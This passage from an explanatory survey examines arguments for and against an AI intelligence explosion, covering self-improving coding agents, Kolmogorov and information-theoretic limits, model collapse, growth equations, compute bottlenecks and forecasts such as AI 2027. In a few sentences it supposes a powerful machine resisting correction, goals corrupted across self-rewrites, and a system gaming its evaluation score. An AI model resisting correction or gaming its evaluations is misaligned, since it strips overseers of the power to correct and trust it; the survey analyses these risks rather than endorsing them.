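In the original approach, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent can be better at the first without being better at the second. Their system, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, therefore judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. For the proportionality thesis, the finding suggests that a better product isn't always a better designer, even in a system where both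 are coding agents.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reported that an agent's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% without any change to the language model. Earlier systems usually modified an agent after studying a single failure. This system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The resulting software scored 96.9% with a different language model.

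Such a high score leaves little room for further gains on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues' mathematical model of the process has a ceiling too. It treats an agent's design as a list of L choices, of which d are wrong, and a task as something that depends on k of them. The chance of success is then

((L − d)/L)ᵏ.

If an agent has 100 choices and each task depends on three of them, it succeeds about 51% of the time with 20 wrong choices and about 73% with ten. Once every choice is right, no further improvement is possible, so the model describes a process that levels off rather than an explosion. The researchers built this limit into the model, so it doesn't show that real agents have one.

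SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code, also shows signs of levelling off. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "Agent Framework Saturation" as a critical negative result in its account of SICA. If the language model stays fixed, changes to the surrounding software will probably stop helping at some point. That would be a limit of the method, and neither Rice's theorem nor Löb's predicts where it lies.

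Good test scores also don't show how an agent will perform on other tasks. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) makes this point about SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and adds that their gains don't establish that the agents are safe. One precaution is to keep some tests hidden. A system called AIDE² accepts a change to itself only after an evaluation on hidden tests.

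### When a guarantee matters

A system can make progress even if most of its changes fail. If only one rewrite in ten helps, 80 attempts will produce about eight useful ones, and an archive makes it easy to return to an earlier version after a bad one. Mistakes about a machine's goals may be much harder to undo, because a powerful machine with the wrong goals might resist correction. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting those goals, the chance that they survive 100 rewrites is about 37%.

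Tests might not reveal the corruption either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. The argument again uses Rice's theorem, applied here to the property of staying safe. The paper also argues that any limited checking method that never rejects correct evidence would pass every stage of some possible series of modifications even though the system was unsafe.

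Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety. Rice's theorem alone doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Designers might build a machine that can rewrite everything except a filter on its outputs, and prove that the filter will always remain in place. He discusses such restrictions but regards them as sacrifices, for instance of the system's freedom to modify itself. He also accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, though the computation may be impractically large.

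The lack of a guarantee could still slow an explosion. Governments might forbid self-improvement without a proof of safety, or a machine might refuse to build a successor because it couldn't prove that the successor would share its goals. In Chalmers's terms, either decision would be a motivational defeater, so premise 3 could still be true. AI companies that already use AI systems to develop new ones rely on experiments and tests, and the theorems don't prevent them from continuing.

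## Can a closed system give itself new information?

Researchers supplied the tasks that showed which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes had worked. Some critics argue that a system without such outside help can't improve itself much, because a program can't produce information it doesn't already contain. They rely on theorems from Kolmogorov complexity theory and Claude Shannon's information theory.

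### Mahoney's bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a text or a program, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list will print them. Switching from one programming language to another changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

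In 2008 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this measure to set a limit on self-improvement. As Yampolskiy reports, Mahoney considered an endless series of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program prints the next, which is better at reaching a fixed goal. He proved that the complexity of Pₙ grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. Here n counts rewrites, each of which may take any number of computing steps.

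The bound is easy to derive:

1. Anyone who has P₁ can produce Pₙ by running P₁ to get P₂, running P₂ to get P₃, and stopping after n − 1 rounds.
2. A single program can do all this if it contains P₁, a short loop and the number n.
3. P₁ and the loop take up the same space whatever n is.
4. In binary, n takes about log₂ n digits, and at most about as many again to mark where the number ends.

If K stands for complexity and c for the fixed cost of the loop, then

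K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + 2 log₂ n + c.

Suppose P₁ has a complexity of a million bits. After a billion rewrites, its complexity can have risen by at most about 60 bits plus c. Even that gain could be useless, since a program that only adds one to a counter at each rewrite can grow in this way.

Yampolskiy took the bound to imply that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. But the bound applies only to programs that receive no input, a condition Mahoney included in his definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a message to a mailing list, he excluded agents that get outside information on how to improve, and random changes selected by a test that the agents did not choose. Three months later, in a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he also excluded machine learning, education and evolution. He conceded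 there that, under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program whose output would improve with more running time.

### Learning chess from the rules

A Twitter user called Anton turned the same idea into an impossibility argument. He said that intelligence is the ability to predict the world, and that a better predictor must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity. Since no program can print one more complex than itself, he concluded that none can print a more intelligent one.

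The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects the claim that a better predictor must be more complex. A bad predictor can be very complex, because a full description of it has to include all its mistakes. One commenter gave the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program could store a hundred measured positions and draw straight lines between them. A shorter program could calculate the whole curve more accurately from the starting position, the velocity and the strength of gravity.

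Through self-play, a program can become much more capable with almost no increase in its complexity. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and random moves, and it became stronger than the best human players. Suppose that the rules, the learning procedure and the seed for a random-number generator take up a million bits, and that the trained network has 50 million 32-bit numbers. The network fills 1.6 billion bits, but running the million-bit program again would recreate it exactly, so its complexity is at most about a million bits, plus a few dozen to specify when to stop training.

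On these figures, the program goes from random moves to superhuman play while its Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes. Mahoney's bound holds throughout but puts no useful limit on how well the program plays. A program that searched every line of play to the end would be even shorter, though far too slow to use. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time, and training is meant to find good moves in the time available.

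Yampolskiy also mentions an argument that a machine can't produce more intelligence for the same reason that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. The comparison treats intelligence as a conserved quantity, like energy. Skill at chess is evidently not conserved, and the argument gives no reason to think that skill at designing machines is.

Closed systems can stall for other reasons. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster. If its owner runs it on its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second time and soon nothing. It stalls because it has a limited set of optimizations, and the program's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't predict at what point it will stall.

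Complexity does limit one kind of ability. Another commenter on the forum post cited a theorem that only a highly complex program can learn to predict *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity. A closed system therefore can't become a good predictor of everything. A system with access to data can get the extra complexity from the data, just as a short interpreter can run a very long program if someone supplies it.

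### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has its own version of the objection. The mutual information between two things, written I(M; X), is the number of bits that one of them reveals about the other. Let M be the toss of a fair coin and X the report of a witness who is right nine times out of ten. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the report removes about 0.53 of it. Now let Y be an account by somebody who has only heard the report. The data-processing inequality states that

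I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X).

If the second person also makes a mistake one time in ten, the account contains about 0.32 bits of information about the toss. However clever the second person is, the account can't contain more than 0.53 bits.

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) applies the inequality to AI. Here M is the process in the world that produced the training data, X is the data, and Y is a model trained on them. Y could also be the tenth in a series of models, each trained only on the output of the one before. None of these models can contain more information about M than the original data did. For example, if the data don't settle whether a new drug works, a model can't find out by training on them more.

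The inequality is true, but it doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The number determines its factors, so in information theory's terms Cole added no information, yet nobody had known the factors before. Much of mathematics, programming and engineering design consists of working out what existing knowledge implies.

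An experiment in the current version of the paper supports the same point. Zenil and his co-authors used 48 hidden rules to generate strings of 0s and 1s. They revealed the first 16 bits of each string and tested several methods of predicting the next 64. The predictions improved as they let the methods search through longer candidate rules, even though the 16 bits stayed the same. The best method was right 74.8% of the time. A small neural network trained on the same bits was right 54.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

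The comparison favours the search methods, because the hidden rules came from the same set of 11,250 that they searched. The results also count slightly against Zenil's recommendation to give shorter rules more weight, since the best method weighted all rules equally, while one that favoured short rules was right 65.4% of the time. But the experiment shows that a system can learn to predict better from fixed evidence, which the data-processing inequality might seem to forbid.

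### Training a model on its own output

Zenil is mainly concerned with language models that learn from text they have written themselves. Suppose a model answers a certain question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and engineers train a successor to match its answers. Standard training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the frequency of answer x in the training data and Q(x) is the probability that the new model gives it. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. If the engineers have unlimited answers and train the successor perfectly, it will also say "yes" 70% of the time, and so will every later model. Exact training on a model's own output leaves the model where it was.

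Real training uses a finite sample. If the engineers collect 100 answers, 66 of them might be "yes", and the successor will then answer "yes" 66% of the time. The next sample will vary around 66%, and nothing moves the figure back towards 70%. The figure drifts from model to model until one of the two answers disappears and can't return. Geneticists call the same process genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare genes by chance.

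Diversity here means the probability that two answers drawn at random from the model are different. It starts at 42% in this example. If each generation learns from N answers, diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. It halves in about 69 generations when N = 100, and in about 693,000 when N = 1,000,000. Rare outputs are the most likely to be lost. An output expected to appear once in a sample has roughly a 37% chance of not appearing at all, in which case the next model never learns it.

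The computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues found this sort of decay, usually called model collapse, in real language models and image generators. The formula suggests that sampling alone would cause it only slowly when the samples are large, but real training introduces other errors that could speed it up.

Zenil and his co-authors compared a closed loop with two open ones. Each loop started with eight true bits of a hidden string and ran for 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the system added its own prediction to the evidence each round. In the open loops, it learned the true value of one more bit each round. That bit was chosen at random in one loop, and was the bit the system was least sure about in the other.

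| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden rules found (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own predictions | 53.8% | 1 |
| The true value of a random bit | 99.0% | 42 |
| The true value of the most uncertain bit | 100% | 48 |

All three systems agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so the closed one had no internal sign that anything was wrong. True answers helped both open systems, but the one that chose its own questions needed about five rounds on average to find the rule, compared with about seven for the one that used random questions. A more capable system can get better evidence by asking better questions, and Zenil and his colleagues recognise this as a plausible source of accelerating improvement.

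### What Zenil withdrew

The paper first appeared in January 2026, and the current version is much more cautious. It describes some formulations of the argument as too strong. Zenil made those claims himself in an earlier version.

The earlier version offered "a formal mathematical proof of the inevitability of model collapse". The proof assumed that the share of training information from outside the system, α, shrinks towards zero. The current version's mathematics shows that this assumption isn't enough to make collapse inevitable. With unlimited samples, each round of training multiplies the model's error by 1 − α. If α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the error remaining after each of those rounds is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of the original. It falls to 1% after 99 rounds and continues towards zero, even though α is also shrinking towards zero.

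If α shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains for ever, because these shares have a finite sum, whereas the first series adds up to infinity. The result in this simple model therefore depends on the total amount of correction over time, rather than the share in any one round. With finite samples, it also depends on their size and on whether engineers keep the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues reported in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if engineers add each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing them.

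Zenil had also claimed that the systems in singularity arguments must reach the condition α → 0, because they supposedly need less and less outside input. But his definition of outside information included feedback from the environment and results confirmed by an independent checker. A robot scientist that ran experiments without human help would be completely autonomous and still have plenty of outside information. Good's argument doesn't require a machine cut off from the world. In the current version, Zenil accepts that a highly autonomous system can still seek outside evidence, and warns against equating autonomy with collapse.

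A third change concerns the remedy. In the earlier version, causal and algorithmic methods could get new knowledge even from synthetic data. In the current version, these methods help a system search for explanations but are not exceptions to the laws of information. The remaining claim covers only closed loops, so it is narrower than a universal theorem that AI systems can't improve themselves.

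### Measurements on 26 language models

The current version adds measurements on 26 versions of published language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to test whether they behave like Solomonoff induction. This ideal method of prediction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full, but some researchers have argued that language models approximate it.

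Zenil and his co-authors used a small imitation of the ideal method. Their version combines 177,591 simple rules for generating strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2. If a predictor of this kind gives a component a weight w, it can never fall more than log₂(1/w) bits behind that component on any string. They compared theirs with one of its components, a basic method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. That component has a weight of 0.10, so the limit is 3.32 bits.

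All 26 models exceeded this limit on their worst string of 24 digits. The best was 4.5 bits behind the counting method, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means the model gave the string a probability about a hundred billion times lower than the counting method did. On strings of up to 256 digits, the gap levelled off for the three models nearest the limit but kept growing for three others tested at these lengths.

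These striking failures at an odd task count against the claim that language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. They are not evidence about self-improvement, because none of the models was training itself or a successor. People can do AI research even though they would probably fail the test too. The weight of 0.10 is also somewhat arbitrary, and Zenil and his co-authors limit their conclusions to models that predict digits in this format.

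### From closed loops to "not near"

The paper's subtitle is *The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*. To get from the mathematics to a claim about when an explosion might happen, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. A model that only imitates its own output does not improve.
2. Any self-improvement in the near future will consist of this kind of imitation.
3. So there will be no intelligence explosion in the near future.

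The first step is right, if improvement means better predictions about the world. The second is false of the way developers already train AI systems, which uses several kinds of outside signal:

- *Proof checkers* accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.
- *Program tests* show whether code gives the right output, and how fast it runs.
- *Experiments* yield measurements that the model can't make up.
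- *Users* correct mistakes, rate answers and abandon tools that don't work.

The encyclopedia article *Recursive self-improvement* describes Voyager, a 2023 agent that asked a language model to write code for tasks in the game Minecraft, revised the code according to what happened in the game, and kept the programs that worked. Although the language model wrote all the code, the system was open because results in the game determined which programs it kept. AlphaZero's training was open in the same sense, since AlphaZero generated all its own games but couldn't change the rules that decided who won.

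Zenil and his co-authors concede that frontier AI systems now include components of this kind, but doubt whether these are general enough to produce reliable improvement across many fields. In the earlier version, Zenil argued that AlphaZero had a perfect judge in the rules of the game, and that no such judge exists for language, open-ended reasoning or the physical world. Another AI model used as the judge may have faults of its own, and a system judged by a simple score may learn to raise the score without doing the task any better.

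This is a serious problem, but a judge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that one proposed change in ten is a real improvement, and that a test passes 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it passes 80 good ones and 180 bad ones, so it isn't much use alone. If a change has to pass three independent tests of this quality, about 51 good ones and 7 bad ones get through.

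The calculation holds only if the tests are independent. Three AI judges with the same blind spots would be little better than one. The study of 26 models gives some reason to doubt that AI judges are independent. After accounting for everything the simple rules could explain, the researchers found that the models' remaining quirks were correlated, more strongly within a family of models (0.47) than between families (0.29). They call this finding exploratory, but if it holds up, developers have a reason to prefer proof checkers and experiments to a second language model as a judge.

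The condition in the subtitle is weak. Zenil and his co-authors use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building explanations that can be run and tested, such as programs, equations or causal models. They accept that an ordinary neural network would qualify if it built such models, tested them against independent evidence and kept those that survived. A coding agent that writes a program, runs the tests and fixes what fails already does part of this.

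They also say that a system would refute their thesis if it kept making verified discoveries in changing fields without building such models or using independent tests. An intelligence explosion among systems that test their work would not refute it, so the thesis could be true even if an explosion began next year.

Anyone arguing that an explosion is not near would have to show that outside checks are too slow, too scarce or too easy to fool. That is plausible for drug development, where trials take years. Delays in AI research vary widely. An engineer can time new code in seconds but may need months to learn whether a new training method works on a very large model. Zenil and his co-authors don't estimate these delays, and they state that their paper doesn't derive a date or a probability for the singularity.

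## When improvement accelerates, and when it reaches a true singularity

Each gain may be harder to make than the last, even for a system with plenty of outside evidence. If difficulty grows much faster than ability, self-improvement slows and no explosion follows. Walsh argued from complexity theory that AI systems will run into many problems of this kind.

Suppose a task of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and a computer can finish cases up to n = 40 in an hour. A computer 1,000 times faster will get only to about n = 50 in an hour, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If computers double in speed every year, the largest n they can finish in an hour rises by one a year, so exponential progress in hardware brings only linear progress on the task. An algorithm that tries every possible order of n items takes n × (n − 1) × … × 1 steps, which grows even faster than 2ⁿ. If a computer can handle at most 20 items this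 way, one 1,000 times faster can handle only 22.

Walsh added that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, and that AI researchers often use heuristics, or rules of thumb, that work well in practice. But he thought heuristics had limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence would do badly at some classes of problem. Yampolskiy accepted this in *The Singularity May Be Near* but replied that a superintelligent machine doesn't have to solve every problem, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. A machine can far surpass people while facing the same limits they do.

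### Approximate answers and small advantages

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lays out the argument from complexity theory step by step. On this argument, most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes, and nobody can solve large cases of them. The best AI will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, so it will gain only slightly greater rewards, and the long-run consequences will be small. Gwern calls the argument valid but thinks each of its main premises is doubtful or false.

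For example, the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. The fastest known method that works for every list takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which for 85,900 cities is a number with more than 25,000 digits. Researchers have still found the shortest route for a list of that length, because the list wasn't a worst case. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

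The argument also assumes that small advantages have small effects. Gwern points out that such advantages can build up over a long series of actions, each with some chance of a blunder. Suppose a project has 200 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. Cutting a worker's error rate from 2% of steps to 1% raises the share of such projects they finish from about 1.8% to about 13%, a more than sevenfold increase.

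The technologist Ramez Naam applied the complexity argument to self-improvement. He calculated that if designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a machine only 70% as intelligent as itself. Twice the work yields √2, or about 1.41, times the team's intelligence, which is about 70% of the AI's. Gwern replied that the AI could do better by copying itself, and that Naam had no reason to hold the amount of computation fixed.

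Naam's calculation also assumes that each designer starts from nothing. Suppose instead that each design builds on the last, so that an AI at level N has to do only the extra work needed to get to N + 1, which is about 2N units. If it does N units a year, this takes two years, whatever N is, and intelligence rises at a constant rate for ever. If the total work grew only in proportion to N, the same reasoning would give exponential growth. So whether there will be an explosion depends on how much harder design gets as the designers improve, not just on whether it gets harder.

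Thorstad doubts that ability will keep ahead of difficulty. He argues that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found, for instance, that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks slow down a process with several parts. If writing code and running experiments each take half of a research project's time, an AI that writes code instantly will only double the project's speed.

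### The growth equation

People who model self-improvement often put difficulty and ability into a single equation,

dA/dt = kAʳ.

A is the AI systems' capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that rate. The returns exponent, r, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. If r = 0, A rises by the same amount every year, as in the revised version of Naam's example. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger but the percentage growth rate falls. If r = 1, the percentage growth rate is constant, so A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

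The case r = 2 is easy to solve. Dividing both sides by A² and integrating from a starting value of A = 1 gives 1 − 1/A = kt, so

A = 1/(1 − kt).

This curve reaches infinity at t = 1/k. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. The speed follows this curve with k = 1/4, so it becomes infinite after four years.

The table shows how long growth takes for other values of r. In every case, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so A initially grows at 10% a year.

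| r | Years until A = 10 | Years until A = 1,000 | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | 612 | never |
| 0.9 | 26 | 100 | never |
| 1 | 23 | 69 | never |
| 1.1 | 21 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

A becomes infinite only if r is above 1, but moving r from slightly below 1 to slightly above it changes the time to the first tenfold gain by only a few years. With an r of 1.1, the singularity is a century away. Predicting a date therefore requires knowing k as well as r, and how long the equation will remain accurate.

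### Estimating the returns to AI research

Recent estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. As Ord presents it, the equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, to account for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

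Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many of them the available computers can run. If the number of computers stays the same, labour is proportional to A and the returns exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find means that β is above zero, but this prevents acceleration only if the difficulty rises faster than the extra labour can make up for.

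Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point as the returns exponent does. The ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. For computer chips, it seems to have been roughly five, since chip density doubled about 20 times over four decades while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. This estimate attributes all the gains to researchers, though they also required ever more expensive factories. Still, it shows that ideas can get much harder to find in a field whose returns are well above the threshold. Those returns didn't lead to an explosion because people, rather than the chips, did the research.

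For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the range of estimates was very wide and included values below 1.

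They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. Each year from 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, these figures give a ratio of about 0.96.

An estimate this close to 1 is inconclusive, because small errors in the data would move it across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting university research would lower the growth of inputs and so raise the ratio. The existing studies also provide little independent confirmation. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's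 both draw heavily on the same estimates from 2024.

The model may also be wrong. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion might multiply them a thousandfold. The model also treats better AI as more workers rather than more intelligent ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

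### Does compute hold research back?

AI research needs computers to run experiments as well as people or AI systems to design them. If the supply of computers stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, experiments may become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model of such a bottleneck, only labour's one-third share of research input grows. This cuts every estimate of the ratio by two-thirds, to below 1. The same data can therefore support a forecast of either acceleration or a slowdown, depending on how the model treats compute.

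In that model, extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute, though less and less efficiently. Economists also use a formula in which it can't. If labour L and compute K have equal weight, research input is

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ (rho) says how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that ρ is −0.2, that L and K both start at 1, and that L then grows without limit. The term L^ρ shrinks to zero, so F approaches (½)⁻⁵, or 32. Davidson gives a similar figure in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold.

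This ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 2 if ρ is −1, and 1,024 if ρ is −0.1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily labour replaces compute. Labour could readily replace compute in the first of their two models, but not in the second, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems.

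*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some support to the second model. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large systems most also take the most compute to find and test. If so, a company can't avoid the bottleneck just by running many small experiments.

Compute isn't fixed, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. While that continues, a model that holds compute fixed will underestimate progress. But the growth depends on investors, factories and power stations, and better software alone can't sustain it.

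### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord showed that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He considered the more general form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting value A₀ is

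t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*. If it is infinite, A never reaches infinity.

If f(A) = A², the first doubling from A = 1 takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take one unit of time in total. If f(A) = A log A, the doublings also get faster, but the nth takes about 1/n units of time. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time.

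Growth of the second kind is still very fast. If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,618 after two, 528 million after three and about 5 × 10²³ after four. Ord thinks this growth could occur in practice, for instance if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number.

He also argues that continuous equations leave out the generation time, which is how long one pass round the self-improvement loop takes. If every generation takes six months, only eight fit into four years. Suppose the first system scores 10 and each successor's score is the square of its predecessor's. The eighth successor scores 10²⁵⁶, which is enormous but still finite. Any fixed minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however large the gains.

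Ord proved that a singularity requires two things. The generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the gains must add up without limit. Neither condition has much to do with how dramatic the growth would look:

- Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after just over two years. But there is never a singularity, because the generation times have no finite sum.
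- Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. There is a singularity after about 100.6 years, yet after 99 years A has risen by only about 416.

Real generation times almost certainly can't shrink to zero. Ord notes that a loop in AI development can take decades for a new way of printing chips, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

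He also concludes that whether there is a singularity depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, which nobody can measure. Returns above 1 over the range observed so far are some evidence of acceleration, but they can't confirm a singularity, and returns below 1 can't rule one out.

### The curve in AI 2027

A dispute over the scenario *AI 2027* shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published the scenario in April 2025 with a model of when AI systems would be able to automate coding. Part of the model extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In one version of the curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

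A physicist who writes as titotal objected in June 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date whatever the data. If the first doubling takes six months, all the doublings together take 60 months. The starting time horizon makes little difference. The curve reaches 2,048 hours in about 41 months if today's time horizon is one hour, and in about 55 months if it is one second. On an exponential curve with a doubling every six months, starting from one second instead of one hour would delay the result by almost six years.

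Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but defended the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. People can work on projects of any length, so an AI system that matched them in every respect would have an infinite time horizon, and a curve that describes progress towards such a system has to reach infinity at some point. A new model has since replaced the revised one.

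Ord's analysis supports Lifland. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were, not that it had infinite intelligence or even human ability at other kinds of work. So it isn't absurd for the curve to reach infinity. The more serious problem is that the timing depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the reduction were 5%, all the doublings together would take ten years instead of five, and the two curves are hard to tell apart from a short run of noisy data.

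### A fast explosion with no singularity

With a lower limit on doubling times, Yudkowsky's series would have no singularity, because speed would never reach infinity, but growth would still be fast. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, speed would double every month, which is a 4,096-fold increase each year.

If an intelligence explosion happens at all, Ord thinks growth would probably start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI systems took over more of the work. It would then settle into a faster exponential once generation times could shrink no further, and finally level off. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

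Davidson and Houlden put rough probabilities on finite outcomes like these. They guess that once AI systems had fully automated AI research, and if compute stayed fixed, there would be a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. They based these guesses on the uncertain estimates of returns, and a severe compute bottleneck would make them too high. But a proof that capability can never become infinite would not be a reason to lower them.

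## What forecasts claim and what the record to 2026 shows

Davidson and Houlden's probabilities apply only once AI systems have fully automated AI research, and other forecasters estimate when that will happen. Bringsjord is dismissive of their dates. He told Mind Matters that he first heard these ideas in an AI class at Brown University in the early 1980s, and that the date "always keeps getting moved out". He suggested that believers bet on the dates they pick.

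In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027.

### What the forecasters are predicting

Roughly, a superhuman AI researcher exists when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that a "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

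Together, these forecasts in effect predict at least the start of an intelligence explosion, because Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to speed up later work. In Chalmers's terms, a machine better than top experts at virtually everything would be AI+, though not necessarily AI++.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expected the same sequence but was less confident about the date. Assuming no slowdown, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

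Other forecasts are about milestones short of an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company could reach this point while people still decided what to research. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a median of about three years until AGI, or human-level AI, which an intelligence explosion might or might not follow.

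### Extending a trend

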